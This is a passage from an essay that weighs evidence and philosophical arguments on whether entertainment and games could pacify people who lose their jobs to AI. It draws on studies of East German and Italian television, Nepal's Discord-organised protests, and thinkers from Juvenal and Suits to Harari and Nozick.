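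This is the closest thing to a successful test of Amodei's suggestion, but the calm did not last. The survey ended in February 1989, and by November mass protests had helped to bring down the Berlin Wall. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes a later study in which Kern again used the gaps in reception, this time to examine the protests. He found that protest spread in much the same way with or without West German television, and concluded that the broadcasts had not helped to spur it. The finding also suggests that entertainment did not make viewers much less willing to protest, since areas with good reception would then have been noticeably quieter. People who say in a survey that they are somewhat more content with their government can evidently still join a revolt once it looks likely to succeed.

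East Germans also differed from the people Amodei was worried about. Nearly all East Germans had jobs, and one of their complaints against the regime was a lack of entertainment, which West German television eased. Americans who lose their jobs to AI will already have plenty of entertainment. Their main complaint will be the loss of work, which more entertainment would not fix.

### Entertainment television in Italy

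Italy is a democracy where entertainment affected voters. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built up Mediaset, a group of commercial channels that showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, and no news until 1991. By 1985 about half of Italians could receive a good signal. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places that got the channels early with similar places where the terrain delayed them by a few years.

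When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party won more votes in places that had early access to his channels. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) put the difference at just under one percentage point in their working paper, and it lasted for five elections. In 2013 it disappeared, and the same places gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party led by a former comedian who had been very critical of Berlusconi. Loyalty to Berlusconi therefore can't explain the whole effect.

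The estimated effect on turnout is slightly positive for all six elections and statistically significant for 2013. The effect on votes was concentrated among people who had been under 10 or over 55 in 1985, the groups that watched the most television. The older viewers became attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. Those who had watched as children were about 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics as adults and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. They also did worse on reading and arithmetic tests.

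Durante and colleagues believe that this made them more receptive to simple political messages. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, prefer a cultural explanation, that the programmes passed on values and a view of the world. Either way, the programmes reduced political interest in people who grew up with them but not in those who were already adults, and most people who lose their jobs to AI will be adults.

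The voting results are more worrying for anyone who hopes to prevent political strife. People who had watched more entertainment kept voting, and some of them moved to populist parties. Support for such parties is one of the main forms that strife over jobs could take, as it did among European voters who lost out to robots. Entertainment might therefore make that strife worse.

Television viewers mostly sit and watch, while players act, talk and compete, so television in either country is not a close match for an immersive game. The nearest direct evidence on games is *Teens, Video Games, and Civics* (2008), a survey of 1,102 American teenagers by Lenhart, Kahne and colleagues for the Pew Research Center. Nearly all of them played. Those who played most were about as politically and civically engaged as those who played least. Players who discussed their games on websites and forums were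 more engaged than other players, though this may be because engaged teenagers are more talkative. There is no sign in the survey that games make young people less interested in politics.

### Nepal and the politics of a gaming app

In September 2025 young Nepalis used Discord, a chat service originally made for videogame players to talk during games, to help choose a prime minister. About a fifth of young people in the Nepali labour force were unemployed, and many were angry about corruption and the wealth that politicians' children displayed online. On September 4 the government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and Discord, because they had not registered with the authorities.

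On September 8 large crowds of young people protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and police shot and killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day protesters set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

With no government in place, protesters debated what to do next on a Discord server that attracted more than 100,000 members and was run by the youth organisation Hami Nepal. They held polls on who should lead the country and settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for her stand against corruption. Their representatives proposed her to the army and the president, and the president swore her in as interim prime minister on September 12, with elections to follow in March.

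Only about 7,700 people took part in the final poll, and roughly half chose Karki. Nobody could check whether voters were Nepali or had voted only once, and the army and the president made the actual decision. But the server let thousands of strangers argue, agree on a candidate and negotiate within days.

Later that month, a Moroccan group called GenZ 212 also used Discord to organise protests over hospitals, schools and jobs. More than a third of young Moroccans in the labour force were unemployed. The group's server grew to about 200,000 members within weeks. Players have also spread political messages inside games. In 2020 Hong Kong activists put up protest slogans on their islands in *Animal Crossing*, and Chinese online shops soon stopped selling the game.

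None of this proves that gamers are more likely to protest. Most people on the Nepali server were there for politics, and they could have used another chat service if Discord hadn't existed. But the case does show that the technology that makes games sociable also makes it easy to organise. To relieve loneliness, an online game would have to let players talk to each other, which would give a large number of unemployed people somewhere to discuss a shared grievance. A government could remove or monitor the chat, but the game would then lose much of what makes it good for people without colleagues.

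Nepal's ban also shows that taking entertainment away can be dangerous. The protesters had older and more serious complaints, but the ban gave them a reason to act at the same time. In the East German town of Marienberg, an official order to remove a satellite dish serving 4,000 households led to massive protests. If a government kept the unemployed occupied with games, a long outage or a rise in the subscription price could cause a political crisis.

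### How well each route holds up

Researchers have shown that people without jobs spend a lot of time on games, but have not tested whether this leaves them too busy for politics. That looks unlikely, given how much free time the unemployed have. At most, games might prevent some spontaneous disorder on a particular evening.

The evidence that games improve mood is better. Games probably make many players a little happier, especially if they play for less than three hours a day. No one has tested whether they do the same for people who have just lost a career, or tested the assumption that people in a better mood would be less politically active.

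The idea that games could replace the sense of purpose a job gives is also untested. Games can provide company and goals, but the research on retirement suggests they can't easily provide the social standing that unemployed people lose.

The evidence on attention conflicts. East German viewers became more supportive of their government but later helped overthrow it. Italian viewers kept voting and moved towards populists, which contradicts the idea that entertainment keeps adults out of politics. The Nepal example contradicts only the stronger claim that people who spend their time on gaming platforms will be politically passive.

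All of this evidence concerns existing games and television. AI could produce much more absorbing games, and people might respond differently to them. Before then, researchers could learn a good deal by repeating the Japanese study with people who have recently lost their jobs, and asking them about voting and protest as well as their mood.

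## Older versions of the idea and the objections to them

Writers imagined versions of this idea long before Amodei did. Some described pacification, in which rulers use entertainment to keep people from causing trouble. Others thought play would be the best way to spend a life once machines did the work. The two societies might look alike, since people in both would spend their days playing, but the objections to them differ.

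### Bread and circuses

The best-known version of pacification comes from the Roman poet Juvenal. In his tenth satire, written early in the second century, he complained that the Roman people, who had once handed out military commands and high offices, now longed only for bread and circuses. The bread was grain that the state gave to many of the city's residents, and the circuses were mainly chariot races.

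Juvenal blamed the Roman people more than their rulers for "bread and circuses", though people usually quote the phrase to describe rulers who buy obedience. He wrote that Romans had lost interest in politics once they no longer had votes to sell. The emperor Tiberius had moved the election of magistrates from the people's assemblies to the Senate in AD 14. So in Juvenal's account, Romans lost their power before they settled for entertainment. The same could happen with AI if people lost their influence along with their jobs and only then received the videogames.

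Crowds at the chariot races still made political demands, shouting them at the emperor, who attended in person. In Constantinople in 532, supporters of rival chariot teams joined forces against the emperor Justinian, burned much of the city and tried to replace him. The historian Procopius put the number of dead at more than 30,000.

### Brzezinski and "tittytainment"

A modern version appears in *The Global Trap* (1996 in German, 1997 in English), a bestseller about globalisation by Hans-Peter Martin and Harald Schumann, journalists at *Der Spiegel*. The book opens at the State of the World Forum, a conference that Mikhail Gorbachev's foundation held in San Francisco in autumn 1995. According to Martin and Schumann, participants expected that a fifth of the working-age population would be enough to run the world economy in the twenty-first century, and that the other four-fifths would need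 something to live on and something to do.

Martin and Schumann write that the answer was "tittytainment", a blend of "tits" and "entertainment". They credit the word to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's former national security adviser, and explain that he was thinking more of a mother's milk than of sex. According to the English text, which Andresen (2002) copied into a mailing-list post, a mixture of "deadening entertainment and adequate nourishment" would "perhaps" keep the world's frustrated people in fairly good spirits. The bookseller JS Group advertises the idea as bread and circuses "without nearly so much bread".

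The evidence that Brzezinski coined the word "tittytainment" is weak. Martin and Schumann quote the businessman Washington SyCip saying that the economy would not need more workers, but they quote no sentence from Brzezinski in their passage on tittytainment. They report that everyone was using the word, but not when Brzezinski used it or to whom.

He was at the forum. Andrew Ferguson's magazine report, the Washington Examiner's *The Global Brain Trust*, lists him among the guests at the opening dinner, and a short follow-up, the Washington Examiner's *Big Think Revisited* (1997), names him again. But Ferguson never mentions tittytainment. He was making fun of the event and recorded a lot of odd talk, including a suggestion to cut the world's population by 90%, which won an ovation, so he would probably have used the word if everyone had been saying it. Meisen (1995), in *State of the World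 Forum*, a letter to supporters of his campaign for a global electricity grid, does not mention the word either, although Meisen was scheduled for a roundtable on globalisation.

These omissions don't prove much, because most participants missed most of the conversation. The forum held 28 roundtables, and the ones Meisen attended had 20 to 30 people each. Martin and Schumann also say that the organisers let only three journalists, including Martin, attend everything. But their guest list is more impressive than Ferguson's. They describe George Bush and Margaret Thatcher meeting the world's new business elite at the Fairmont, whereas Ferguson writes that neither attended the forum proper and that both came for an hour-long television discussion the morning after its closing session. Ferguson also found film stars, New Age healers and politicians who were all out of office, which makes the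 forum sound less like a place where powerful people decided what would happen to the unemployed.

Later writers made the claim stronger. Michéa wrote in *The school of ignorance and its modern conditions* (1997) that Brzezinski proposed tittytainment as a solution and that the forum accepted it after a debate. His only source is *The Global Trap*. He dropped the "perhaps", much as some headlines in November 2026 dropped the "might" from Amodei's remark.

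One book credits Brzezinski with the word, but nobody has shown that he recommended the policy. Even if he did coin it, he may have been describing a future he disliked. In *Out of Control* (1993), he had criticised rich countries for their self-indulgence and blamed television for encouraging it. People have also made up quotations for him. Myth Detector, a fact-checking site, traced one about reducing the American population by 100 million to a conspiracy book by another writer. That case doesn't involve Martin and Schumann, who were at least reporting on a conference Brzezinski attended, but it is a reason to be careful with sinister remarks attributed to him.

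### Play as the best life after work

The philosopher Bernard Suits had a much more hopeful view of a life of games. The hero of his philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who goes hungry in winter because he played all summer while the ant stored food. Suits defined playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, could put the ball in the hole by hand, but agrees to use a club because otherwise there would be no golf.

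Suits then imagined a society where machines supply everything people want, scientists have answered every question, and nobody needs to work. He concluded that people would have nothing left to do except play games, since a game is the one activity in which people want the obstacles. Someone who missed carpentry could still build a house by hand, but it would be a game because the machines could provide a house at once. Suits thought this was an ideal life, and that it gave people a reason to value games even now.

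At the end of the dialogue, the grasshopper has a vision in which the people of this utopia decide that a life of games is hardly worth living. They convince themselves that handmade houses are better than the ones computers build, come to see the computers as enemies, and ban them. Suits thought more highly of games than almost any other philosopher, but even he could imagine people turning against the machines because they wanted to be useful.

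John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, defends a similar future in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work makes many people's lives worse and that they should welcome its end. He worries more that AI could leave people's efforts with little effect on the world, for example if machines made all the important discoveries. People could try to keep up by merging with the technology, or they could put their efforts into games, where the outcome matters less to the world but the effort is still their own. Danaher prefers games, which for him include chess clubs as well as simulated worlds.

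### Harari's "useless class"

The historian Yuval Noah Harari falls somewhere between these two groups. In May 2017, when Amodei was at OpenAI, the *Guardian* published Harari's essay *The Meaning of Life in a World Without Work*. Harari expected AI to create a "useless class" of people whose work nobody needed. He thought a basic income could support them, but that keeping them occupied and content would be harder. He suggested computer games as one possible answer, because they could offer more excitement than the world outside.

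Harari also argued that such a life could be meaningful, though it sounds like pacification. He compared religion to a virtual reality game in which believers collect points by obeying rules and hope to reach the next level when they die. Shoppers, in his view, collect points too, by buying cars and taking expensive holidays. He told TIME that the idea of games filling the gap left by work sounds dystopian until one realises that people have played such games for thousands of years. In Nextgov's *The Post-Human World* (2017), he accepted that most philosophers would call a life spent inside entertainment "a far worse world", then asked how a virtual reality game differs from a religion.

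In a reply on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, Danaher argued that the unemployed people in Harari's future would know from the start that they were playing a game, while religious believers don't think they are playing one. Believers think God made the rules, and they might stop finding any meaning in those rules if they came to see them as arbitrary.

Danaher was more persuaded by another of Harari's examples, the cockfights that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz studied in Bali. The Balinese knew that a cockfight was a game, but their standing in the community depended on it, and they kept holding cockfights after the government banned them. Football matters almost as much to some people elsewhere, but they usually have jobs, families and other projects as well. Danaher thought it was hard to say what would happen if games made up most or all of a person's life.

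Philosophy Talk's *Does Work Give Our Lives Meaning?* asks whether meaning is the right standard for judging a world without work. This is a good question to put to Harari, because a person can find life meaningful while being poor and having no say in how their country is run.

Nobody has reported that Amodei read the essay or took his idea from it. But a famous historian was discussing games for the unemployed in a national newspaper around the time Amodei made his remark, so the idea was less eccentric then than it seemed to many people in 2026.

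### Where Amodei's remark fits

The table compares the remark with these older versions.

| Version | What people live on | What the entertainment is for |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenal | Free grain | Satisfying people who have given up on politics |
| *The Global Trap* | "Adequate nourishment" | Keeping a frustrated majority in fairly good spirits |
| Harari | Probably a basic income | Keeping people content and giving their lives meaning |
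| Suits | Whatever they want, from machines | Giving people the only thing left that is worth doing |
| Danaher | An income that doesn't depend on work | Skill, friendship and achievement |
| Amodei's remark | Not reported | Easing political strife |

The reported purpose puts the remark closer to pacification. The problem Faisal quotes from the Journal is political strife, whereas a follower of Suits would have named something like boredom or a lack of purpose. If millions of people lost their jobs and were miserable but caused no trouble, a government that wanted only calm would have no reason to give them games, but Suits and Danaher would still think games were worth having.

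The Journal's account of the remark is about a sentence long and doesn't show what Amodei would have said about that case. He could have meant that games might make life without a job worth living and reduce strife as a side effect. His later essays fit this reading better, because they describe games as something people enjoy for their own sake. The wording of the remark still favours pacification, but not by enough to settle what he meant.

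### Games do not pay the rent

The objection that people without wages need money before they need games applies only if the games are meant to replace an income. Nearly everyone in the table assumed people would have enough to live on. If Amodei assumed this too, his suggestion was about what people need besides money.

A practical worry is that a government short of money might provide the games now and put off a basic income, because games cost far less. If the games worked, fewer people would complain about the delay.

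### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the most famous argument against a life of pleasant illusions. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. While their bodies floated in a tank, they would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They could choose their next two years of experiences, and once inside they would not know they were in the machine.

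Nozick expected people to refuse. If pleasant experience were all that mattered to them, they would have no reason to refuse, so something else must matter too. He suggested that people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them, and that they want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. He added that they want contact with a reality that people did not invent. A critic of Amodei's idea could say that unemployed people would lose the same things in an immersive game.

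But most games differ from Nozick's machine because players know that they are playing and can stop. A player who learns to beat a difficult opponent has really learned to do it, and the friends she makes on her team are real friends. Danaher similarly says that the skills, emotions and friendships in a game are real even if its world is not. The objection is stronger against passive entertainment, or against a future game in which AI characters pretend to be the player's friends and make sure everyone wins.

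Researchers have also questioned whether people refuse the machine for Nozick's reasons. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked American students to imagine that they were already in the machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% stayed. Half stayed even when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Many people apparently want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real.

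Dan Weijers tried to remove this preference in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When he gave people a scenario much like Nozick's, 84% turned the machine down. He then asked others to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was the familiar option. Of this group, 55% chose the machine.

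These studies weaken but don't refute the claim that nearly everyone values reality above pleasant experience, because 45% still chose reality for the stranger even though the machine offered him a more enjoyable life. The participants were also imagining a choice that nobody has ever had to make.

De Brigard's prison scenario is the most relevant to unemployment. Somebody with no job and little money might sensibly prefer a game to everything else in their day. But that preference would be very weak evidence that the government was treating them well, just as 87% of people choosing to stay in the machine doesn't show that prison is acceptable.

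### Calming people who have a just complaint

Suppose an insurance company replaces 5,000 clerks with AI, its shareholders get richer, and the clerks get nothing. The clerks may have a just complaint about how the company divided the gains. If they do, somebody owes them a remedy, or at least a good reason for refusing one. A free game that made them stop asking would be neither, so giving them one would wrong them even if they loved it and never felt angry again.

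Two philosophers help explain what is wrong with this. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished between reasoning with people as equals and treating them as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". A government that responds to a complaint by adjusting the mood of the person who made it is managing that person. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argued that anger can be the right response to an injustice even when it does the angry person no good. On her view, the clerks' anger is partly a correct judgement about what happened to them, and soothing it away does not show that the judgement was wrong.

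One reply is that losing a job to a better technology is not always an injustice. Electric light put lamplighters out of work, and few people think towns should have kept gas lamps for their sake. That is right, but the clerks could accept the machines and still object to getting nothing. Another reply is that governments have a duty to prevent riots, which hurt people who had no part in the decision. That duty gives governments a reason to calm a dangerous crowd, but they still have to deal with the complaint afterwards.

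The objection is weak against play that people choose. A clerk who is fairly compensated and spends the next year playing games is enjoying her freedom, and telling her she ought to be marching would be insulting. The case is harder to judge if she has no money and nothing else to do, since she may choose the game only because every alternative is worse.

One useful test is whether a government could tell players why it was paying for the game. In the 1990s, American cities openly funded late-night basketball leagues to keep young men out of trouble, and people still came to play. But those leagues were meant to prevent crime, while a game funded to stop people from protesting would discourage something they have a right to do. Most governments would prefer to keep quiet about that purpose, and many players would be angry to discover it.

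### Strife as bargaining power

Another objection is that people could lose power as well as jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and economies have served people reasonably well partly because governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies needed workers. If AI can replace people in these roles, those in charge will have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI system ever tries to seize control. These losses of influence could also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer needed human labor could use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

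*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil money depend less on their citizens' work, and many of them have invested too little in their people. Drago and Laine fear that states and companies with income from AI would behave the same way. They want stronger democratic institutions and AI tools that make individuals more capable, so that ordinary people keep some power.

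Amodei has expressed a similar fear about workers losing their economic leverage. Applied to his old remark, the argument runs as follows:

1. People whose work nobody needs cannot put pressure on anyone by going on strike.
2. They can still vote and protest, and governments may still fear disorder.
3. Entertainment that pacifies people makes them less likely to use this remaining pressure.
4. So it weakens them at a time when they have little other power.

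On this view, strife is partly how people who lose their jobs bargain for a share of the gains. Oil states provide some evidence. As protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the sultan of Oman ordered the creation of 50,000 jobs and a monthly payment for people looking for work. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending, much of it on housing and jobs. Neither government depended on its citizens' taxes, but both evidently feared unrest. They also used the police to stop protests, which costs less, and AI could reduce that cost further.

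In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote because they feared revolution. A promise of money would not have been enough, since the elites could have broken it once the danger had passed, while the vote was harder to take back. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people who lose their jobs to AI should try to win something permanent, such as a legal right or a share in ownership, while governments are still worried about them, and games that ended the strife early could take away that chance.

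One good reply is that governments in rich democracies treat pensioners well because they vote in large numbers, even though they do little paid work. That suggests people can lose economic leverage and keep political influence, although pensioners also benefit from younger voters who expect to be old. The comparison with oil is disputed too. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

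Strife can also hurt the people who take part in it. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns against governments and foreign occupiers between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Some of that difference may be because people turn to violence when their chances are already poor. But if games prevented a few riots and left people free to organise and vote, they might strengthen the displaced workers' position.

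The claim that entertainment makes people less politically active is the step most open to doubt, because the evidence for it is weak. If games don't pacify people, they won't take away their bargaining power, but they also won't ease political strife in the way that critics took Amodei to be suggesting.

### Advice from an interested party

An AI company benefits when the public stays calm, because angry voters might demand higher taxes, limits on layoffs or a ban on new data centres. If calm replaces compensation, the people who lost their jobs bear the loss. The company might also earn money by selling AI both to employers who replace workers with it and to game studios that use it to entertain those workers. The head of such a company is therefore a poor judge of how much strife is too much.

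A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Amodei's interest was also smaller when he made the remark, because he was an employee of OpenAI, which was purely a nonprofit until 2019, and did not yet have a company of his own. His later proposals to tax his own industry also count in his favour.

It also matters that Amodei was writing to colleagues. People use workplace chats to try out ideas, including bad ones, and most would sound foolish or sinister if a newspaper published their messages years later. The public should want AI researchers to discuss mass unemployment long before it happens. Researchers who expect reporters to read every message may stop writing down their worries, which would make it harder to find out what they knew. According to Faisal, Amodei raised the idea in debates, so his colleagues had a chance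 to tell him what was wrong with it.

The people who would have received the games were not part of that conversation. Their absence would matter a great deal if a government took up the idea, though it hardly matters in an exchange between colleagues. Officials could deal with much of the problem by offering people the cost of the game in cash, which they could spend on the game or on rent.
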